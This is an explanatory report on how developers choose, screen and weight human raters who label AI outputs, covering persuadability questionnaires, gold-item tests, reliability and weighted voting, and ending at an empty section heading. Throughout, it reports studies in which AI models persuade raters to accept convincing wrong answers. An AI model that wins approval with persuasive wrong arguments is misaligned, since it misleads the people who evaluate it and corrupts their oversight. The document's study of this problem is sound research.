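Even advice containing deliberate absurdities improved accuracy by 17.7 points. Sabouri and colleagues warn that suspicion alone could explain some of this gain, because 65% of the claims were false. A participant who called every claim false would have scored 65%, well above the 56% participants averaged before seeing any advice. Each style also appeared with only five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims.

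### Which studies looked at individual differences?

Only one of the six studies related a characteristic of the judges to their accuracy in its main analysis, and that characteristic was a belief about the topic.

| Study | Results on individuals | Characteristics related to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Share of raters whose error rate rose | None |
| Michael and colleagues | Accuracy of the best judges | None |
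| Khan and colleagues | Spread of accuracy, confidence and calibration | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | Averages for two groups | Beliefs about COVID-19, with experience of language models as a control |
| Marusich and colleagues | Share of people who beat the AI | None, although participants took a numeracy test and answered questions about AI |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Spread of accuracy gains | None, although participants rated their own general knowledge |

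None of the six studies selected raters by prior knowledge, cognitive reflection, need for cognition or trust in AI and then compared their preference labels with those of unselected raters. Wen and colleagues and Khan and colleagues came closest, but they filtered people by performance on the task itself. Neither team put the rejected applicants through the main test, so neither can show how much its filter improved the labels.

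## How are raters chosen today, and whom do the filters remove?

Developers already select raters, usually for agreeing with the researchers, holding a degree or paying attention. None of these criteria shows whether a person can recognise that a persuasive answer is wrong. Each also changes whose judgement goes into the training data, as a cut-off on cognitive reflection or need for cognition would.

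### Agreeing with the researchers

One of the fullest accounts of rater selection is several years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs by quality, and the researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement with their own answers. Candidates also replied to prompts that called for tact. The researchers scored these replies from 1 to 7 and aimed for a 6. They also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The cut-offs were soft, and the final choice was subjective.

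A rater can agree with researchers without being resistant to persuasion, because the same answer can fool them both. Suppose a test has 100 comparisons, and in 20 of them the wrong answer is the more persuasive one. The researchers label the other 80 correctly but choose the wrong answer in 15 of the 20. Two candidates each get 64 of the other 80 right. The first is never fooled by the persuasive wrong answers, while the second is fooled whenever the researchers were, so the second agrees with the researchers more often.

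| Candidate | Correct labels | Agreement with the researchers | Passes at 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fooled | 84 | 69 | No |
| Fooled like the researchers | 69 | 84 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, and researchers with time to check answers would probably do better. Their advantage is smaller when an answer is too long or specialised for them to check.

Screening did not make the InstructGPT raters agree more often. The team hired a second group from the same companies without a screening test, and these raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Both groups clearly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the older GPT-3. Neither result shows which group judged better, since two people can agree because the same argument persuaded them.

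### What developers disclose now

Laboratories have since become less open about whom they hire. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the detail about raters came from the early papers. OpenAI gave no further information for GPT-4 or later models. Anthropic said in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, but did not explain how those platforms choose them.

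Companies have also wanted different things from a filter. In its early work in 2022, Anthropic chose not to filter raters by agreement, hoping that varied views would make up for looser checking. For Llama 2, Meta tested candidates' reading, writing and grasp of its guidelines, but Chalkidis could not tell whether these tests applied to raters or only to people who wrote example answers.

Public datasets are better documented. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia collected from over 6,400 raters. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. Nvidia encouraged them to search the internet but banned them from using language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let raters use both search engines and leading language models.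 This improved the reward model by 3.2 points on the project's tests, compared with 1.1 points when raters received only extra guidance about each item. These tools can help a rater check a claim, but if the language model also accepts a convincing wrong answer, the rater may record the model's mistake.

Nvidia also filtered the labels. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale of preference strength, and the researchers kept the three labels that agreed most. They dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This removes careless labels, but also those from the one or two people who noticed a flaw that the others missed. Suppose a persuasive wrong answer has an independent 60% chance of fooling each of five raters, and all of them express equally strong preferences. At least three will be fooled 68% of the time, and the three remaining labels will agree perfectly whether they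 are right or wrong.

Other projects use tests of attention or consistency:

- *PlaylistEval* (2026) made 10% of its items trivial questions and discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed one.
- *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how attractive images are, removed 16 of 145 raters for rating the same item too differently on two occasions, giving nearly the same score to everything, or answering too fast.
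- *Omni-Reward* (2025) relied on a small group of PhD students and dropped 15% of its samples because they could not agree.
- *UniSRM* (2026), which concerns the quality of synthetic speech, gave candidates a qualification test with gold items and excluded raters who kept failing such items.

Of these checks, only gold items with persuasive wrong answers would test discernment, because someone can pass a trivial attention check and still believe a well-argued mistake. *UniSRM* also discarded every pair on which most raters disagreed with a label from Google's Gemini model. In a project about factual answers, the same rule would discard the cases in which most raters had correctly overruled the AI.

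The choice of raters affects the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two groups of raters in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 items where each group agreed internally, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Experts also disagreed with each other on half of all items. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the dataset's creators used education, such as whether a person had a degree, to decide who counted as an expert. There was no independent record of which answers were right, so we can't tell whether the experts judged better or just differently.

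### What is the rater there to do?

Coyne distinguishes three roles, each with its own test of a good rater, so a filter that suits one role can undermine another.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. InstructGPT is an example, since its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Testing candidates for agreement with the designers makes sense here, and designers can overrule any label they dislike. Selecting for resistance is harder to justify, because a rater who sees through an answer that would have fooled the designers is not reproducing their judgement. But Coyne suggests that the designers may want the model to meet an independent standard, such as accuracy. If so, they should choose raters who are good at applying that standard.

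The case for selection is strongest when raters supply evidence about facts. Whether a medication dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it is fair to exclude a rater who often accepts wrong doses. Even then, the developer should select raters who can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, not just raters who resist persuasion. When raters instead supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive, removing people who are easy to persuade would be like running an opinion poll and leaving out anyone who might change their mind.

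Selecting for resistance is hardest to defend in the authority role, where raters' claim to decide rests on being a random or representative sample of the public. People who are easily persuaded will also live with the model's behaviour. A resistance test would exclude them, rather like the literacy tests that some American states once used to keep people from voting.

If a preference produced by a misleading argument isn't really the person's own, that is a reason to show every rater the opposing argument, or give them more time, before they decide. It doesn't justify replacing the raters who were misled with people who were harder to mislead.

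Survey evidence also suggests that a narrow panel would miss many preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of five countries about which model answers they preferred. People within each country differed considerably, but the default answers of 21 language models all suited the same 41% of preferences.

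### When inconsistent raters are also more lenient

Removing unreliable raters can change the standard that the rater pool applies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests and moved average ratings by over 13 points.

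Their measure of inconsistency was indirect. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

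The ratio is near 0 when a person gave similar scores to everything within a theme, and near 1 when those scores varied as much as they would in a random selection.

The researchers split the raters at the median ratio. The consistent half rated requests as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half. Dropping the inconsistent half would raise the whole group's average by only about 6.6 points, half of that gap.

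The figure of 18.6% is also hard to interpret. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took their majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms contains 150 requests, so 17 changes would be about 11%, which is still large for a step that looks like routine data cleaning. The published figure may combine both comparisons, since the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%.

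The result doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, or that the people removed were careless. One rater might give every request about weapons a 90 and every request about privacy a 30. Another might give 90 to requests for harmful instructions and 10 to requests for historical background, whatever the theme. The first rater has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1, so the filter would remove the second rater, who paid attention to what each request was for.

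Other parts of the study give more direct evidence that ratings are unstable. One person in a second dataset rated the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, although the researchers had to judge for themselves which requests were equivalent.

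None of this measures persuasion, because a rater who falls for the same wrong argument every time is still consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, which they describe as an open question.

They tested whether personal traits could predict which raters would be inconsistent. Age, education, politics and several psychological measures had almost no predictive value. After adjusting for these traits, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between people for only about a ninth. A developer might therefore learn more by looking for subjects that produce unstable labels than by looking for unstable raters.

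### Who would fail a test of careful thinking?

A minimum score on the Cognitive Reflection Test would remove more women than men. Shane Frederick introduced the three-item test in 2005 and reported results for 3,428 people. Men averaged 1.47 correct answers and women 1.03. About 40% of people got at least two right, and 17% got all three.

These figures allow a rough estimate of who would pass, if men and women apply in equal numbers and reflection follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The gap between the averages is then about 0.4 standard deviations.

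| Score required | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three | 48% | 32% | 40% |
| All three | 22% | 12% | 35% |

With the lower cut-off, women pass at about two thirds the rate of men. US government guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four fifths as a sign that a hiring test might be discriminatory. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, but screening with a reflection test could partly select by group even if nobody intends it. Differences in skill and confidence with numbers seem to explain some of the gap, so trick problems that need no arithmetic might narrow it.

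Differences between educational backgrounds are larger. In Frederick's samples, 78% of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got at least two problems right, compared with 15% at the University of Toledo. Few applicants for rating work come from either extreme, but a cut-off would favour people from selective universities. Raters may already be well educated. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, about 90% had a degree and three quarters were under 35.

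Filtering raters by need for cognition would probably exclude fewer women. A 1996 review by John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and colleagues found little difference between men and women, though people with more education tended to score higher. Age matters most for fluid intelligence, which tends to decline from early adulthood, so a cut-off on that trait would remove many older people. The evidence on age is less clear for the other two traits.

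Losing variety among raters can matter even to someone who cares only about factual accuracy. Coyne points out that people in different situations notice different harms, so similar raters may all miss the same one.

### Separate panels for facts and values

One answer to these worries is to divide the work by the kind of judgement involved, as Coyne recommends. A developer could ask pharmacists who have passed a test with gold items whether a dose is right, and ask a representative panel whether a model should take sides in a political dispute. That way, a test designed for factual questions wouldn't reduce the say that women or people without degrees have over values.

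This seems the best solution available, but many outputs contain both kinds of content. Advice about a vaccine, for example, makes claims about side effects and takes a tone towards hesitant people. Two panels could judge the same answer, one for accuracy and one for tone, but someone would then have to decide how much each score counts in training. Coyne acknowledges this problem but doesn't solve it. Someone also has to decide which questions are factual, and a developer who classified a contested question as factual would take it away from the public panel.

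### The same rater on a bad day

All these filters treat quality as a fixed trait, but a rater who judges well in the morning may judge badly after six hours of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use "rater state" to mean a person's current mood, attention and self-control, as shaped by working conditions. Their argument about strain also applies to ordinary fatigue. A hiring test measures how a person performs that day, often when rested and keen to get the job.

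Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that working conditions can matter as much as traits. A bonus with feedback improved people's judgement and a time limit worsened it, although neither experiment measured fatigue.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters often share the same conditions. If a company sets the same quota for everyone, their mistakes may go in the same direction, and checks based on agreement won't reveal the problem. Shared conditions also reduce how much a developer gains from hiring more people. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent raters that n raters are worth:

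n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine.

Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who compare ordinary answers, and preference datasets rarely record workload or breaks. A developer could check whether strain lowers accuracy by spreading gold items, which have known answers, across each shift. If nearly everyone's accuracy falls in the last hours, shorter shifts would help more than a stricter hiring test.

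## How much would screening raters by these traits help?

Hiring only the applicants whom a questionnaire rates as hardest to persuade would probably reduce how often wrong arguments succeed by about five percentage points, and it might not make the labels more accurate. Testing applicants directly on persuasive answers could help more, but only if people differ enough in how well they judge such answers. Both methods also assume that someone who resists persuasion on one topic today will resist it on another topic next month.

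### Is persuadability a stable trait?

Talk2AI, the Italian project with four weekly conversations per person, has some of the best evidence on whether people respond consistently from one occasion to the next. Stable differences between participants accounted for 38% of the variation in reported opinion change, and measured factors such as trust explained another 17%. With those measured factors set aside, one person's answers from two different weeks would correlate at about 0.46 (0.38 / 0.83).

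That is moderate stability, but *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) kept each participant on one topic and one AI model throughout, so the stability may not extend to other topics. Someone who reported a large change every time may have been easy to persuade in general, or only about climate change.

*Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), by contrast, suggests that screening would help little. The researchers analysed 1,284 changes in participants' confidence in their own opinions after debates involving people and AI agents. Differences between participants explained almost none of the variation. But this was a weak test, because the fitted model implies that confidence stayed the same in about 60% of ordinary conversations. A participant could also gain confidence from a partner who agreed and lose it to one who didn't, so the changes would cancel out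 in that person's average.

A person might also resist one form of persuasion and give in to another. Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion*, asked 651 people in Britain and the Gulf states to imagine that a member of their online group wanted volunteers to test an app. They wrote versions of the story with and without each of six persuasion techniques. For example, about 500 group members had already installed the app in one version, and only about five had in another. They then measured how much each technique increased people's willingness to take the risk.

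The traits that predicted this increase depended on the technique and the country. People's appetite for emotional experiences was strongly associated with yielding to a likeable developer, but only in the British sample. A combination of need for cognition, appetite for emotion and faith in intuition was the best predictor for reciprocity, the pull to return a favour. The study used imagined requests rather than arguments about facts, so it provides little direct evidence about rating. But it suggests that a single persuadability score could hide a lot of variation across techniques and countries.

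### A questionnaire designed for scams

The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, or StP-II, is an attempt to produce such a score. In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) assembled it mainly to study who falls for fraud. It has 54 statements in ten groups, including need for cognition, self-control, attitudes to advertising and the wish to own unusual things. People rate how much they agree with each one. A short form keeps three statements from each group.

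More than 6,600 people answered the full questionnaire through a BBC website and rated how believable they had found ten common scams. Their total questionnaire scores correlated with their believability ratings at only 0.25. Modic and colleagues say they can't yet conclude that the scale works in other contexts.

They also did not give the questionnaire to the same people twice. They report good internal consistency (0.81 for the whole scale in the BBC sample), which means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with related ones in the same sitting. This doesn't show that they would get the same score a month later. The closest evidence is in *The reliability paradox* (2017). Hedge, Powell and Sumner gave students a different questionnaire, which covered two of the same traits, and repeated it three weeks later. Reliability between the two sessions was 0.70–0.88 for premeditation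 and 0.87–0.91 for sensation seeking. Answers to the StP-II are therefore probably fairly stable too, but people who describe themselves the same way each time may still behave differently.

Jones and colleagues gave the short form to the students in their first three experiments. In each experiment, scores were weakly related to who changed their answer, and the relationship was reliable only in the third and largest. The estimates were similar in size, so the smaller experiments may have had too few participants to detect it. With all three combined, persuaders succeeded 3.9 percentage points more often with students who scored one standard deviation higher in susceptibility (p = .005). The margin of error puts this difference between roughly 1 and 7 points.

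Need for cognition accounted for most of this. Its three statements predicted about as much as all thirty, and people who enjoy thinking were persuaded less. This result is not entirely secure, because after a correction for testing ten groups of statements, it remained significant for changes in confidence (p = .009) but narrowly missed significance for persuader success (p = .054).

### What the questionnaire would gain

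Suppose that a developer gives applicants the questionnaire and hires the least susceptible 20%. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score of those hired is

φ(t) / p

standard deviations better than the average applicant's, where p is the share hired, t is the cut-off and φ(t) is the height of the curve at that point. For the top 20%, this is 0.280 / 0.20 = 1.40. At 3.9 points per standard deviation, persuader success would fall by about 5.5 points.

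When the model's track record gave no clue to whether it was right, it succeeded with 71% of its wrong arguments. Screening that hired the top 20% of applicants would reduce that to about 65.5%. Hiring the top 10% would reduce it by 6.8 points, only 1.4 points more, and the developer would have to test ten applicants for every hire instead of five. For comparison, the bonus and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study reduced the rate at which people followed wrong advice by 22 points without any screening.

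The biggest assumption is that a correlation found among psychology students at one American university also holds for paid raters. Raters are usually older and work for hours at a time. They may also have already passed other tests, which would leave less variation among them for a new test to detect. The calculation also assumes that the effect is as strong at the far end of the scale, where the developer is hiring, as it is elsewhere.

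Unlike the students, job applicants also have a reason to flatter themselves. Few would agree with "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", one of the three need-for-cognition statements. The students answered after their conversations, when some had just learned that the adviser had misled them, so even their answers may partly reflect the experiment.

Shaw and Nave's results imply a much larger gain from the same trait. Given their pooled odds ratio of 0.46 for need for cognition, selecting the top 20% of raters on that trait would cut how often raters follow wrong advice from 79% to about 56%. But their trick problems probably overstate the benefit. The difference between 5.5 and 23 points shows how much any forecast depends on the task.

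### Would the labels be more accurate?

A 5.5-point fall in the success of wrong arguments helps only if the success of right arguments falls by less. Jones and colleagues estimated a single effect for both kinds of argument, so nobody knows whether less susceptible people were more discerning or only more stubborn. The table shows how the top 20% would do in two cases. In the first, the trait reduces the success of right and wrong arguments equally. In the second, it reduces only the success of wrong arguments, which would have to fall twice as much to produce the same average effect.

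| | Right arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted | d′ | Correct, if half the arguments are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 81% | 71% | 0.32 | 55% |
| Same effect on both | 75.5% | 65.5% | 0.29 | 55% |
| Effect on wrong arguments only | 81% | 60% | 0.62 | 60% |

If the effect is the same for both, the developer turns away four applicants in five without getting more accurate labels. The result could also be better than in the second case, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who enjoy thinking accept more of the strong arguments.

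Researchers could settle this by testing whether the questionnaire predicts resistance to wrong arguments better than resistance to right ones, and Jones and colleagues have published the data needed to try. The test should use only conversations in which the model's track record gave no clue about whether its argument was right, since otherwise students might be responding to its past errors.

The existing data could probably detect only a large difference between the trait's effect against wrong arguments and its effect against right ones. The standard error of the combined estimate is about 1.4 points (3.9 divided by its z-score of 2.79). If the data were split in half to compare the two effects, the standard error of the difference would be at least twice as large. If the trait worked only against wrong arguments, the test would have at best about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.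 If it worked twice as well against wrong arguments as against right ones, the chance would be about 15%, and a reliable test would need around nine times as many participants.

Screening for low trust in AI has a clearer downside. *Just the Facts* (2026) combines experiments in which AI models argued against conspiracy theories. For each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, the conversation reduced belief in the theory by a further 2.1 points. Trust made no difference in the control groups, so trusting participants were not just becoming less convinced anyway.

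If trust has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the least trusting fifth of applicants would average 2.1 points below the mean. The models' arguments would lower their belief by about 4.5 points less than average. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the average reduction was 13 to 17 points, so a panel chosen for distrust would miss between a quarter and a third of the benefit of correct arguments.

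### Testing raters on persuasive answers

Instead of using questionnaires, a developer could test applicants on items with known answers, accompanied by convincing arguments, some for right answers and some for wrong ones. Applicants can't pass such a test by describing themselves flatteringly.

The gain depends on how much raters truly differ and how well the test measures the difference:

gain = 1.40 × true spread × √reliability

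The true spread is the standard deviation of raters' real success rates, with the luck of a short test removed. The other part is the test's reliability, which comes from the Spearman-Brown formula given earlier. If one item has a reliability of 0.15, twenty items have a reliability of 20 × 0.15 / (1 + 19 × 0.15), or 0.78. With a true spread of 15 points, hiring the top 20% would gain about 18 points, more than three times the gain from the questionnaire.

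Both inputs are illustrative, and published measurements for raters are hard to find. The inputs also depend on each other when raters answer yes or no. If raters accept 71% of wrong arguments on average, with a true spread of 15 points, the reliability of one item is 0.15² / (0.71 × 0.29), or 0.11. A twenty-item test then has a reliability of 0.71, and the gain is still about 18 points.

The twenty-item test predicts persuadability better than the questionnaire because it measures the behaviour itself. Suppose raters' true persuadability has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a one-standard-deviation difference in questionnaire score predicts a 3.9-point difference in persuadability, the two correlate at only 0.26 (3.9 / 15). Test scores would correlate with persuadability at 0.84. But if the true standard deviation were less than about 7 points, the test would do no better than the questionnaire,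 because chance variation in test scores would outweigh the real differences between raters.

Raters may not differ much in these traits, judging by one result from Jones and colleagues. The 123 students in their first experiment scored between 30% and 67% on 30 difficult questions that came before the conversations. If all of them had been equally able, luck alone would typically have produced scores from about 27% to 71%, so the questions did little to separate them. But these scores measure knowledge and reasoning without any persuasion, and the students might have differed more in how they handled arguments.

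Including right arguments in the test matters as much as its length. Suppose raters' acceptance rates for right and wrong arguments both have a true spread of 15 points, and the two rates correlate at 0.5 because some people accept more of everything. The table compares two twenty-item tests, again assuming the top 20% of raters are hired.

| Test | Right arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted | Correct, if half the arguments are right |
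|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 71% | 55% |
| 20 wrong arguments | 72% | 53% | 59% |
| 10 wrong and 10 right, ranked by share correct | 88% | 64% | 62% |

The test with only wrong arguments selects raters who are less often persuaded by wrong arguments, but the balanced test selects more accurate raters. If the two acceptance rates correlated at 0.8, the gains in accuracy would shrink to about 2 and 3 points.

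The balanced test is also practical. In the study by Wen and colleagues, question raters had up to three minutes per item. At that pace, twenty items take an hour, so finding each rater takes five hours of applicants' time. Writing the items would be harder, since someone has to know the right answer and make the wrong one convincing.

### Why a strong effect can rank people badly

An experiment can show a large effect on average and still be almost useless for ranking individuals, which Hedge and colleagues call the reliability paradox. So even though AI models often persuade people, it may be hard to find out who is most susceptible.

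A well-known example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower when the word is the name of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Nearly everyone slows down, so the effect appears in study after study. To rank people, however, a test needs some of them to slow down much more than others. Reliability measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people:

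reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

If people respond similarly, the top of this fraction is small, so reliability is low even when the measurements are precise. Experimenters who want a clear average effect prefer tasks that people respond to similarly, so the tasks that have become popular in laboratories tend to be poor at measuring differences between people.

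Hedge and colleagues gave students seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart. The slowing in the Stroop task had a reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another, even though each student completed 720 trials per session. Across the tasks' main effects, reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82. One effect with zero reliability was people's tendency to recognise a large letter faster than the small letters that form it. That effect was strong in both sessions, but the size of a student's effect in the first session did not predict its size in the second. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* lists many later studies that also found low reliability.

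The same could happen with persuasion. An average success rate of 71% for wrong arguments could come with a spread between raters of 15 points or only 5. A 20-item test would have a reliability of 0.71 if the spread were 15 points and 0.20 if it were 5.

Very persuasive items make differences between raters harder to see. If an argument fools 95% of people, even most of the better raters get the item wrong. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a developer would need almost three times as many of these items to rank raters as accurately as with items that fool half of them. The most impressive demonstrations of AI persuasion are therefore a poor source of test items.

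Subtracting one score from another can also lower reliability. In one of Hedge and colleagues' tasks, students identified the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. Their speeds had a reliability of 0.74 when the other arrows matched and 0.66 when they didn't, but the difference between the two speeds had a reliability of 0.40. Students who are fast in one condition tend to be fast in the other, and subtraction removes this shared speed but keeps the errors of both measurements.

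Discernment is also a difference, calculated by subtracting a person's acceptance of wrong arguments from their acceptance of right ones. In the balanced test example, raters' acceptance rates had a spread of 15 points but their accuracy had a spread of only 7.5, and the test's reliability was 0.42. Abuelezz and colleagues' study of app requests also subtracted one rating from another, so its changing pattern of traits may partly be noise.

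Better test design can help. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* modified standard laboratory tasks so that people had to pay more attention to the conflicting information. Some of the new versions measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials. Similarly, a developer could test a large set of gold items and keep those that good raters get right and weaker raters get wrong.

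A developer could also extend the balanced test from 20 items to 100, which would raise the gain in accuracy from about 7 points to 9 if the spread is as large as assumed. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which tested more than 250 people over several days, found that measuring a stable trait may take more than one session. Gold items spread over several days and subjects would therefore be a better basis for hiring than the same number in one sitting.

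Whatever the test, the people who pass will be less exceptional than their scores suggest, because some of them were lucky. With a reliability of 0.42, applicants who score 20 points above average are typically only about 8 points better than average. To measure what the screening achieved, a developer has to give the same fresh gold items to the new raters and to some unscreened raters.

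## Is it better to weight raters than to exclude them?

Weighting is better when raters make their mistakes independently, because even a weak rater's label then adds a little information. When most raters fall for the same persuasive answer, a developer can do better by excluding the persuadable ones. Either way, the developer needs gold items to find out which raters are reliable, because judging raters by their agreement with each other undervalues anyone who sees through an answer the others fall for.

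### How much a good rater's vote should count

Suppose several raters judge the same pair of answers and make their mistakes independently. The most accurate way to combine their votes is to give each rater the weight

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of pairs that the rater judges correctly. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who proved it in 1982. A rater who is right 85% of the time gets a weight of 1.73, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better rater therefore outvotes four of the weaker ones but not five. Someone who guesses at random gets 0. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts in favour of the answer they rejected.

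A panel might have one strong rater who is right 85% of the time and 15 ordinary raters who are each right 60% of the time. If all 16 votes count equally, the panel is right 82% of the time, which is worse than the strong rater alone. With the weights, it is right 88% of the time. Excluding the ordinary raters would lower accuracy from 88% to 85%.

The developer has to estimate p from gold items, and a short test can produce badly wrong weights. A rater who gets all 20 items right has an estimated p of 100% and an infinite weight, so that rater alone would decide every pair. About one in eight raters whose true accuracy is 60% would score below half on the same test and get a negative weight. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a gentler weight, p − ½, which gives a perfect scorer 0.5, only five times the weight of a rater who scores 60%. However, this rule can't take full advantage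 of one outstanding rater.

### When most raters fall for the same answer

The rule depends heavily on raters making their errors independently, and a persuasive answer undermines that independence because all the raters read the same words. Suppose ordinary raters are right 60% of the time on most pairs, but only 40% of the time when the wrong answer is persuasive.

| Ordinary raters | Majority right on most pairs | Majority right when the wrong answer is persuasive |
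|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Hiring more raters makes the majority vote more accurate on most pairs but less accurate on pairs where the wrong answer is persuasive. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a panel grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that some shared influence has pushed a typical rater's accuracy below one half. If one pair in five has a persuasive wrong answer, even a very large panel of these raters will get about 20% of pairs wrong.

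A developer who checks how strongly raters' errors correlate might still miss the problem. In this example, the correlation between any two raters' errors is only 0.026. Suppose other raters were right 52% of the time on four pairs in five and 72% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy, 56%, and their correlation would be the same, but a large enough panel of them would nearly always be right because each rater is right more than half the time on every pair. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the general point that voting panels with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

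Persuasive answers also change the comparison between weighting and excluding. The next table shows this for the earlier panel of one strong rater (weight 1.73) and 15 ordinary ones (weight 0.41 each), assuming that persuasion doesn't affect the strong rater at all.

| | Most pairs | Persuasive wrong answer | Overall, if one pair in five is persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 votes count equally | 82% | 28% | 71% |
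| Weighted votes | 88% | 51% | 81% |
| Strong rater alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Excluding the ordinary raters now works better than including them, and would whenever more than about 9% of pairs were persuasive. When one pair in five is persuasive, better weights would not change this, because no number of ordinary raters should overrule the strong one. Even if a thousand of them leaned clearly towards one answer, that answer would be right only 80% of the time, while the strong rater is right 85% of the time.

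AI judges also often share mistakes because they share training data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best judge alone did better than the panel's majority vote, because the other judges' votes mostly repeated each other and reduced the best judge's influence.

Few real raters resist persuasion as well as the strong rater in this example. Excluding everyone else also costs more per label and limits the labels to the judgement of a narrower group. Still, the example shows why a method that is optimal when errors are independent can perform worse than a cruder one.

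### Judging raters by their agreement

Gold items are expensive, so developers often try to work out who is reliable from the labels alone. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. In outline:

1. Guess the right answer for every pair. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a quicker version of the method, starts from a majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by how often the rater agrees with those guesses.
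3. Guess the right answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

The full method works with probabilities instead of firm guesses, and it records which mistakes each rater makes, so it can correct for someone who calls too many pairs a tie. It works well if raters err independently, because then only the truth would make them agree more often than chance.

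Persuasion gives raters another reason to agree. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs, 30 of which have a persuasive wrong answer. Four raters choose the wrong answer in all 30 and get the rest right, while the fifth gets all 100 right. The majority vote is then wrong on those 30 pairs. The method gives the four misled raters an accuracy of 100% and the fifth 70%, the reverse of their true accuracies. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the four already agree with all the guesses.

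The error is smaller when persuasion only tilts people's judgement. In the panel of 16, ordinary raters favour the right answer by 60 to 40 on most pairs, and the wrong answer by the same margin on persuasive pairs. With enough data, the method settles on whichever answer they favour, because that explains the pattern of votes perfectly. The strong rater agrees with that answer on only 15% of persuasive pairs, compared with 85% of the others. If one pair in five is persuasive, the strong rater's estimated accuracy is 71% and their weight falls from 1.73 to 0.90. If more than 36% of pairs were persuasive, the method would rank the strong rater below everyone else.

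Several resistant raters might not fare better than one. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which uses a related method, uses the word "cartel" for any minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's. A minority of raters who resist the same persuasive answers would fit that description.

Even without persuasion, Dawid-Skene can do worse than a plain majority vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes two groups of workers who each know about a different type of item. In this example, majority voting approaches the truth much faster as the data grow than Dawid-Skene, which wrongly assumes that a worker is equally accurate on every item.

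The developer can use gold items, fixing their known answers in step 1 and never letting the votes overrule them. A rater who is right on these items when the others are wrong then gets credit for it. As in a hiring test, some gold items need persuasive wrong answers.

### Reliability weights in reward modelling

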